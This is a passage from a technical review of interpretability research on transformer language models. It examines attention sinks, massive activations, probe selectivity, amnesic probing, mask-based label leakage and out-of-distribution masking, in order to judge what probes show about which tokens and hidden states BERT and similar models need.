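Here $w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}$ are the tokens before position $i$, so a lower score means more of the preceding text can be recovered. In all the models examined, determiners (such as "the") and punctuation had the lowest scores, while nouns had some of the highest.

In the other experiment, they deleted minor tokens from prompts and measured accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and BABILong, which requires finding facts scattered through a long text. The results for Llama-3-8B were as follows.

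| Deleted tokens | MMLU | BABILong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| Punctuation | 41.9% | 35.9% |
| Articles | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Common function words | 36.5% | 33.1% |
| Minor tokens that GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 40.3% | 36.0% |

The context score measures what a trained decoder can recover from a state, whether or not the model uses it. The deletions measure input relevance. They remove the token and its position, so the model processes a different text. Function words help convey meaning, so losing them could reduce accuracy even if the states at their positions stored nothing about the context. Letting GPT-4o choose the deletions makes this less likely, but the remaining text is still unlike ordinary writing.

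The two measures sometimes disagree. Determiners had some of the best context scores, but deleting articles did not change Llama-3-8B's accuracy on BABILong.

Neither experiment measures how useful a hidden state is. That would require leaving the text intact and overwriting the state at a comma or an article. Tigges and colleagues did this for commas in film reviews, replacing the activations there with an average. Deleting a comma could fail to reveal that its hidden state is useful, because without the comma the model might collect the same information at the next word.

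### Relevant words whose states become dispensable

A word can determine the answer even though, in later layers, the answer no longer depends on that word's hidden state. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) asked three 32-layer language models for the capitals of 194 countries. For the question about Italy, they replaced the hidden state at "Italy" after one chosen layer with the state at "France" from another prompt. This changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" in lower layers, but not in roughly the top third of the layers.

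The relevance of the word "Italy" does not depend on the layer, but its hidden state is useful only until other positions have obtained the necessary information from it. The model gives its answer at the last position, so the information must have reached that position by the time the state at "Italy" is no longer needed. *KVComm* (2025) removed or kept the hidden states of individual tokens in Llama models and found that the last token's state mattered most in the later layers, which fits this account.

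Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also replaced the states at all earlier positions with random vectors of the same length. On the questions about capitals, this did no harm in about the top 30% of the layers. Random vectors would probably disrupt any layer that still relied on those positions, so this is good evidence that these layers no longer did.

Another experiment stopped updating the earlier positions at some layer, so all higher layers used the old states. This did little harm from about halfway up, several layers before the states could be replaced with random vectors. In the layers between, the models apparently still needed information from the earlier positions but did not need to process it further at those positions.

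These results depend on the task. In simple arithmetic, a model trained for mathematics tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of its layers. On SQuAD, Llama2-7B performed normally when the random vectors came after layer 25 to 27, but Yi-6B and Mistral-7B never fully reached normal performance. On news summarisation, random vectors substantially reduced the performance of two of the three models. A single vector can easily hold the name of one country, but a model writing a summary probably has to keep attending to the article.

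Chauhan and colleagues observed a similar decline for rules of the form "if A, then B". When they replaced the state at B with one from another prompt, GPT-2's answer changed as intended in about 50% of cases at the first layer and about 5% by layer 6. For rules such as "All blue things are nice", the rate never fell below about 40% in any model, which they interpret as the model returning to the word "nice" in every layer. But the question comes after the rule, so replacing the state at "nice" after the last layer cannot affect the answer. A 40% rate at that point must come from answers that would have matched without the swap, so it is not evidence that the state remains useful.

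### Attention sinks as a rival explanation

A hidden state can be indispensable even if it stores nothing about the text. The attention weights in each head must add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant to that head. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines an attention sink as a token that receives a lot of attention but contributes little content. In large language models, the sinks are typically the first token and some punctuation marks. In BERT, they include [CLS] and [SEP].

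Removing a sink can do damage because the attention it received goes to other positions. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.9 on a sink with value 0 and 0.1 on a word with value 5, so its output is 0.5. Deleting the sink gives the word all the weight and raises the output to 5. Although the sink contained no information, it kept the head's output small.

The first position in a left-to-right model is an example of a token and its hidden state getting opposite answers. The hidden state there cannot summarise the text that follows, but *What Layers When* (2025), which trains small gates to decide where a model can skip computation, found that the gates gave the highest importance to a special token at the start of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that an attention sink there, meaning a position that receives a large share of the attention, prevents over-mixing,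 in which attention blends the positions too much. Models trained without a special start token formed a sink at whichever token came first.

Full stops can play this role too. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined LLaMA2-7B, where one layer's hidden states for a short text contain roughly 40,000 numbers. They found that up to four of these numbers were very large, the largest about 2,600, compared with a median size of 0.2. The large values occurred at the first token and at the first full stop or line break, and later layers concentrated attention on those positions.

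Sun and colleagues replaced these four numbers once, in the layer where they first appear.

| Replacement | Perplexity on WikiText | Average accuracy on five tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Zero | Infinite | 36.75% |
| Average over 100 texts | 5.47 | 68.94% |

The model needs these numbers, but it does not need the specific values they take on a particular text. They act as a constant, like the fixed term $b$ in $y = Wx + b$. When Sun and colleagues gave models explicit constants in the attention step during training, the massive activations did not form. They suggest that delimiters are a good place for such constants because overwriting a full stop loses little meaning. But the experiment covered only four numbers, so the rest of the vector at a full stop may still carry information about the text.

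Massive activations are distinct from sinks. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites work in which a change to training suppressed the massive activations, but the sinks persisted.

A position becomes an attention sink because of its key, whatever content its value supplies. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) blocked attention to the original sink in four models that process images and text, and copied the sink's key or value to another token. Copying the key greatly increased attention to that token, while copying the value made little difference.

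To measure that content, Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, calculate how much of a head's output $o_i$ comes from position $j$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ a_{ij}\tilde v_j\rangle}{\lVert o_i\rVert^2}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $\tilde v_j$ is the value after the head's output matrix has transformed it. The contributions to one output add up to one, but some can be negative. For example, if a word has weight 0.2 and value 1 and a sink has weight 0.8 and value −0.1, the output is 0.2 − 0.08 = 0.12. The word's contribution is 0.2/0.12 ≈ 1.67 and the sink's is −0.08/0.12 ≈ −0.67. Cunningham and Cirone found that the first token usually contributes little despite the attention it receives. Its value tends to point away from other tokens' values, so it cancels weak signals that would otherwise add up.

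A sink can therefore be functionally important. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, set the largest entry of the sink's key to zero in a model that processes video, sound and text. This nearly eliminated the sink, and accuracy on two tests fell from 65.8% to 61.3% and from 54.1% to 48.6%. They conclude that the sink's key carries meaningful information. The result shows that the model needs the sink, but removing a constant with no information about the video would lower accuracy just as much.

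### Which experiment separates the two explanations

Setting a state to zero does not distinguish a store from a sink, because it damages both. The two explanations predict different results for other replacements.

| Intervention on the state | If it stores information | If it is only a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | Damage | Damage |
| Replace it with its average over many texts | Damage | Little change |
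| Replace it with the state from a matched prompt | The answer moves towards the other prompt's answer | Little change |
| Replace only its value and keep all attention weights fixed | The answer moves towards the other prompt's answer | Little change |

The last test is the most specific because it fixes the attention weights, so the position absorbs as much attention as before. Tigges and colleagues used it on the commas in Pythia, and the model's preference moved towards the reversed prompt. They also found that replacing the commas' activations with an average hurt performance on film reviews, which is consistent with the commas storing information. The transplants at the dots replaced keys as well as values, but they made the donor's specific answer more likely, which a constant state could not do. Brauer and colleagues likewise distinguish the dots from attention sinks because the dots'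 contents differ between examples.

Some positions that receive a lot of attention fail these tests. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026) examines language models that receive a graph as a series of tokens. The results of removing the two strongest sinks, or swapping them with other tokens, indicated that these sinks were not the main carriers of information about the graph. In one model, the sinks were padding tokens, which received more attention when the graph contained less real information.

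The same position may also both absorb attention and carry information. In the fine-tuned GPT-2, Chauhan and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high when they set every layer 4 state except the question mark's to zero, so the question mark's state must already have contained the information needed for the answer. But accuracy was low when they zeroed only the full stops, and with the full stops zeroed, it fell as they left more of the other states intact. Missing information cannot explain this. Chauhan and colleagues propose that the other states "dilute" the question mark, as one would expect if the full stops normally absorb attention. Yet the full stops also seem to carry information, since swapping the state at a full stop transferred a fact best at layer 4 too.

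A model can be trained to store summaries of passages in the hidden states at separators. *SepLLM* (2024) trains a model from scratch with attention restricted to nearby tokens, separators and the first few tokens. Information about a distant passage can then reach later tokens only through the positions that remain visible, so the model has to condense each passage into the states at its separators. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces such summaries.

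The evidence for BERT's [SEP] is mixed. Brunner and colleagues showed that different attention weights can produce the same output when a text has more positions than each value vector has entries (64 in the smaller BERT). They therefore remove the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and call the rest effective attention. For example, if three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2 and the weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the output is 0.3. The effective weights are 0, 0.06 and 0.12, which give the same output even though the first position's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.

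On Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens, raw attention in BERT's middle layers peaked at [SEP], but effective attention did not. This supports the view that much of the attention to [SEP] does nothing. But for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, effective and raw attention are identical, so the method cannot show that the attention to [SEP] in a short film review does nothing. The method also keeps the values fixed and examines only one layer's output, so it does not measure how replacing the hidden state changes the prediction.

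The state-mask probe of De Cao and colleagues replaces the state with a learned constant. If [SEP] were only a sink with a nearly constant state, training could in principle have moved the constant towards that state and dropped [SEP] without affecting the prediction. The probe kept [SEP], which is slight evidence that its state stores information. But each layer has one learned vector for all positions, and a vector that draws attention wherever it appears might be a poor replacement for ordinary words.

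A more decisive test would take a positive and a negative review of the same length, keep the attention weights fixed, and copy the values at [SEP] from one to the other. If [SEP] stores a summary of the review, the predicted sentiment should move towards that of the review the values came from. If [SEP] is only an attention sink, the prediction should hardly change.

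## Does a successful probe show what the model knows?

De Cao and colleagues show that a small network, given BERT's hidden states up to a certain depth, can decide to mask the name of the Santa Clara Marriott while keeping BERT's output nearly the same. They describe the depth at which this input-mask probe discards the hotel as the point where BERT realises that the hotel is irrelevant to the question about the Broncos, which goes further than their measurement.

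The conclusion about BERT depends on four further assumptions. The first is that BERT itself uses the information that lets the probe drop the name. The second is that this information comes from BERT's states, not from patterns the probe learned in training. The third is that the output stays the same because the remaining words are sufficient, not because the choice of masked words reveals the answer. The fourth is that BERT's behaviour on a heavily masked text is representative of its behaviour on the intact one.

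### Information a model contains but may not use

Ordinary probes learn to predict a property that people have labelled, such as a word's part of speech. One reason to distrust a high score is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on hidden states from the first layer of ELMo, a language model older than BERT. For their control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 parts of speech, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only memorise a tag for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

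| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's score is little evidence about ELMo, since the same network does almost as well at predicting meaningless labels. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, which helps with both tasks.

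*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks. Its method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had indicated the opposite. The objection is reasonable because a random tag is a function of the word, so a hidden state that identifies its word also contains the tag in a sense. Selectivity is best treated as a measure of how easily a probe can memorise.

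The states may contain information that plays no part in the task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered the tense of other sentences from one model's states with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the model was trained on pairs with mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word embeddings. When the embeddings started from random values, the two figures fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above the 50% expected from guessing. The models were older and simpler than transformers, but the argument does not depend on that difference.

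### Erasing the information

To find out whether a model uses a property, one can remove it and watch the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this in BERT's last layer. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it relied on from the hidden states, trained a new probe on what remained, and continued until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label. For a single direction $\hat w$ of length one, the deletion is

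$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat w)\,\hat w$$

BERT then predicted the words of the text from the altered states. Its input included these words, so its accuracy was about 94% before any deletion. As a control, Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
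| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can detect quite well where phrases start, yet deleting that information does not make BERT's predictions worse. Across all six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much deletion harmed the predictions, though six cases are too few to establish much. BERT may also have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, as they suggest, so the result concerns only the last step of the computation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) finds that two other deletion methods pass control tests that the repeated-probe method fails.

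Many studies delete only the direction their probe found, which usually leaves the information in place. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, gives an example in which a state contains a fact $y$ twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves $(0, y)$, from which a new probe recovers the fact perfectly. The effect on the model's accuracy depends on which entry the later layers used. Accuracy collapses if they used the first, even though the fact is still in the state, and is unharmed if they used the second, even though the model needs the fact.

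In small models that track the depth of nested brackets or whether a count is odd or even, probes trained after a deletion regained their accuracy in every case Jiang checked. On the bracket task, the model lost nearly a third of its accuracy when one direction was deleted, even though the deletion removed none of the information. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy after the deletion of every direction from which a linear probe could recover the fact, but less than 3% after random deletions of the same size.

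This weakens several recent findings that models do not use what probes can decode. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) predicted nesting depth from the states of two-layer transformers with a correlation of 0.67, and deleting the probe's directions did no harm. Blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. The attention result is convincing, but the harmless deletion does not show that the models make no use of depth, and Sharma and colleagues found that the deleted directions help determine where attention goes. The same doubt applies to *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), which reports that deleting probe directions from a puzzle-solving network had about as little effect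 as random deletions.

Experiments that replace whole states avoid this problem. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects and swapped the state at one object's position between images with different counts. In the last layers, a linear probe recovered the count from such states with more than 90% accuracy, but the swap had no effect. This follows largely from the design, because the model takes its answer from the [CLS] position. The middle layers are more instructive, because the swap there changed the model's answer to the other image's count even though the probe recovered the count poorly.

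Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested whether features aligned with a truth probe also affect a language model's answers. They divided the states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few learned directions. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and also by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responded to them. Only two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both changed 13% of the answers, while removing 16 that ranked high only for alignment with the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. Some of the gap between 13% and 6% is expected, because the experimenters chose the shared features for their effect on the answer. On statements they had not used for the ranking, the gap narrowed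 to 12.2% against 8.5%. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) calls a direction "dead weight" if a probe weights it heavily but changing it barely affects the output.

### Training a probe on the effect of an intervention

Unlike all of these, the two probes of De Cao and colleagues learn from how much the model's output changes when they mask tokens or states, rather than from labels of relevance or usefulness. Relying on tense would help such a probe only if tense predicted which tokens or states the model could do without. The objection that decodable information may be unused therefore doesn't apply to the claim that the masked parts are dispensable, because running the model with them masked tests that claim directly.

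A successful probe does not by itself show that the model "knows" which hidden states are dispensable, because a state can be useful without containing information about whether it is needed. In the sentiment classifier, the state-mask probe keeps the states at [SEP], so the layers above apparently depend on those vectors. But the probe may have learned that separators matter and may only be detecting that a vector belongs to one. BERT need not compute anywhere that the state is useful.

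An erasure experiment could settle whether BERT uses the information the probe extracts. Researchers would delete from the hidden states everything that distinguishes droppable tokens from needed ones, train a new probe to confirm that the distinction is gone, and check whether later layers attend to different positions. The deletion would probably also remove correlated information such as part of speech, so the experiment would need a control for that. De Cao and colleagues did not run this experiment, so their results leave the question open.

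### Habits the probe can learn by itself

The probe trains on thousands of texts, so it can learn rules that work for almost all of them. In film reviews, for example, it can drop determiners, punctuation and separators regardless of the review's content. Such a rule reflects the task and the classifier in general, and is not evidence that BERT inferred anything about a particular review.

Applying the probe to the embedding layer is a control that shows what the probe can do without the model's processing. An embedding contains nothing about the surrounding words, so the probe drops tokens at this layer without using their context. In question answering, it already drops conjunctions here, so their removal is not evidence about BERT's processing. In the counting task, it can identify the digits that matter only after the model's first layer, so that ability must come from the model.

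The control is only partial, because a deeper layer can make the same rule easier to learn. If a small network can tell prepositions from nouns more easily after layer 1 than from raw embeddings, it will drop more prepositions after layer 1 without having any more information about the example. The difference between ELMo's layers shows that such effects occur.

The probe can also do some of the reasoning itself. If the state at "Marriott" contains the facts that the Broncos stayed there and that the question is about practising, the probe could combine the two and rule out the hotel. BERT might combine them only in a later layer, or never. Hewitt and Liang argue that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The probe in the BERT experiments is much more limited, with one hidden layer and vectors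 from a single position, so BERT must at least have brought the relevant facts together at that position.

The hotel's late removal may also be partly due to the probe's general tendency to keep proper nouns until after layer 14. That tendency can't be the whole explanation, though, because the probe continues to keep the names that BERT gives as answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses more exact controls for a closely related kind of probe. It trains probes to predict, from a hidden state in a model's step-by-step reasoning, whether patching that state into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising only the position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the true labels among the states at each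 position, which preserves only the position's average success. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one. All 50 probes scored higher than in the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B. These probes evidently distinguish successful states from unsuccessful ones at the same position.

A similar test for the input-mask probe would give it the hidden state of the same word from a different text. If its masks still preserved the output, the probe was relying on the word alone. Another test would train the probe on states from a transformer with random weights, while still masking the input of the real BERT. Those states mix information from the whole text but contain none of BERT's learned computation, so any success would come from what the probe itself had learned.

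### Masks that give away the answer

A selection of inputs can convey information through what it leaves out. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) illustrates this with two inputs that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a label equal to their sum. One network selects which inputs to show, and another predicts the label from what it is shown.

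| $x_1, x_2$ | Label | What the selector shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | $x_1 = 1$ |
| 0, 1 | 1 | $x_2 = 1$ |
| 1, 0 | 1 | $x_2 = 0$ |
| 0, 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The predictor can learn to be right every time, even though the selector hides five of the eight values. The value $x_2 = 1$ alone is consistent with a label of 1 or 2. The predictor can rule out 2 only because the selector would have shown $x_1$ if both inputs had been 1. The prediction therefore depends on the selector's choice as well as on $x_2$. Oosterhuis and colleagues prove that a selector avoids such leakage only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values that selection shows.

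The digit classifier that needed only one pixel is an extreme case. Jethani and colleagues exposed it by training a separate evaluator on randomly masked images, so that the evaluator could not learn the selector's code. With the same single pixels, accuracy fell from 96.0% to 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits.

*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) extends the analysis to switch features, which matter only through the range their value falls in. In its example, a café's profit depends on temperature and drink sales. Below 20°C, the relevant sales are coffee and hot chocolate, and above 20°C they are coffee, iced coffee and iced tea. Temperature matters every day, but if the selector replaces it with 0 on all warm days, the predictor can learn that 0 means "warm", and temperature looks irrelevant on those days.

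They prove that such a pair of networks can miss a switch at least as often as its most common range occurs without losing accuracy. For a switch with two equally likely ranges, this is at least half the time. In their tests, an existing method called INVASE identified the switch in about 51% of cases. The median for their own method, which replaces hidden values with random draws from the data so that a replacement looks like any other value, was 100%.

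De Cao and colleagues avoid most of this by freezing BERT, which then cannot learn a code. But freezing does not satisfy the condition of Oosterhuis and colleagues, because the probe uses a state that contains information about "dull" to decide whether to drop "dull". The probe may also be able to exploit the frozen model's response to the baseline. In the café, any fixed replacement for the temperature is either warm or cold. If the replacement is 25°C, a frozen model gives the same forecast on warm days with or without the real temperature, so the probe can drop the real temperature on exactly those days without a second network having to learn anything.

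Something similar could happen with film reviews. Suppose a frozen classifier with two labels outputs 70% negative when the learned vector replaces every word. For a review it originally judged 90% negative, masking everything causes a divergence of about 0.12, well within the sentiment probe's average limit of 0.5. For a review judged 90% positive, the divergence would be about 0.79. A probe that can tell the verdict from the hidden states could mask all of the negative review and keep the decisive words of the positive one. The empty explanation for the negative review would reflect the verdict and the baseline, not how BERT used the words. This can't happen at the embedding layer, where no state contains the verdict, but it can in deeper layers. Comparing how many tokens the probe keeps for each label would be a simple check.

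In question answering, a probe could reveal the answer through the tokens it leaves unmasked. Once BERT's states indicate that "Stanford University" is the answer, the probe can mask nearly everything else, leaving the model no other answer to choose. In the upper layers, the probe masks more than 95% of tokens but keeps the predicted answer. These masks may show only that the states already contain the answer. The masks from the middle layers, where the probe still keeps other candidates, are better evidence of how BERT arrived at its answer.

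The choice of training objective offers some protection. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show that an explanation built for one label can make that label look too likely by omitting the evidence against it. In their example, leaving "denies" out of the phrase "denies chest pain" in a hospital note could raise a patient's apparent chance of readmission from 55% to 80%. They recommend methods designed to preserve the probabilities of all labels.

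The input-mask probe is trained without the correct label, and its training penalises any change in BERT's whole output distribution. That fits the small change in F1 after masking. By contrast, Schulz and colleagues used the correct label to optimise their masks, and these made an image classifier far more accurate, as we would expect if the label had leaked into the masks.

### Texts unlike anything in the training data

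BERT was pretrained to fill in hidden words, a task that involved only about 15% of the tokens. The sentiment probe replaces 46.3% of tokens with a vector that stands for no actual word. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) observes that tests of explanations usually delete words or insert fixed values, and argues for altered inputs that resemble the training data. It draws on Jacovi and Goldberg's idea of social alignment, which requires an explanation to mean what people take it to mean. People take a word's high score to mean that the model relied on that word, rather than that the model reacts badly to a gap.

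Unfamiliar inputs can cause errors in both directions. If removing a word changes the output, the cause may be the unfamiliar input rather than the lost word, so the probe can keep a token that the model never needed. If the output stays the same, the model may be overconfident on nonsense, like the one that still answered the Tesla question when only "did" was left.

One remedy is to train a new model on randomly masked inputs, as Jethani and colleagues did for their evaluator. Because the masks are random, the model can't learn to infer the label from which words are masked. But the new model has its own weights and may rely on "dull" differently from BERT, so its results don't answer a question about what BERT's own hidden states reveal. Testing the frozen BERT instead means giving it masked inputs of a kind it was never trained on.

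De Cao and colleagues compromise by training a baseline vector to disturb the frozen model's output as little as possible. Li and Janson's optimal ablation rests on similar reasoning. Successful masking shows that the model doesn't need the original words given at least one replacement, but when masking fails, a better replacement might still have worked. The method therefore gives stronger evidence that a dropped token is unnecessary than that a kept token is necessary.

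Success can still be too easy if the baseline vector supplies what the words supplied. All texts share this vector, so it can't contain anything about a particular review. But it can contain what is true of reviews in general, such as a bias towards the more common verdict, and the pattern of masking can then supply the rest of what the prediction needs.

To test for this, one could apply the same masks with other replacements, such as BERT's own mask symbol or words from random reviews. If the output stayed the same with all of them, it would not depend on a peculiarity of the learned vector. Random words are a harsh test, however, because they may introduce a false verdict. The stable F1 after masking is only weak evidence that the unfamiliar inputs did no harm, because this classifier was often wrong even before masking.

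### The claims that survive

For the input-mask probe, the evidence supports these claims:

- With the learned vector in their place, the dropped tokens are together unnecessary for roughly the original output, on average over texts like those in the training data.
- The model's states up to the chosen layer are enough for a small trained network to pick out those tokens.
- If the probe drops a word in one text and keeps the same word at the same position in another, its decision depends on context that the model has brought to that position.

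For the state-mask probe, they are:

- With the learned vector in all other positions, the layers above can produce roughly the original output from the states that the probe keeps.
- A hidden state contains enough information to predict, on average, whether the layers above can do without it, although this information may be no more than the type of token at that position.
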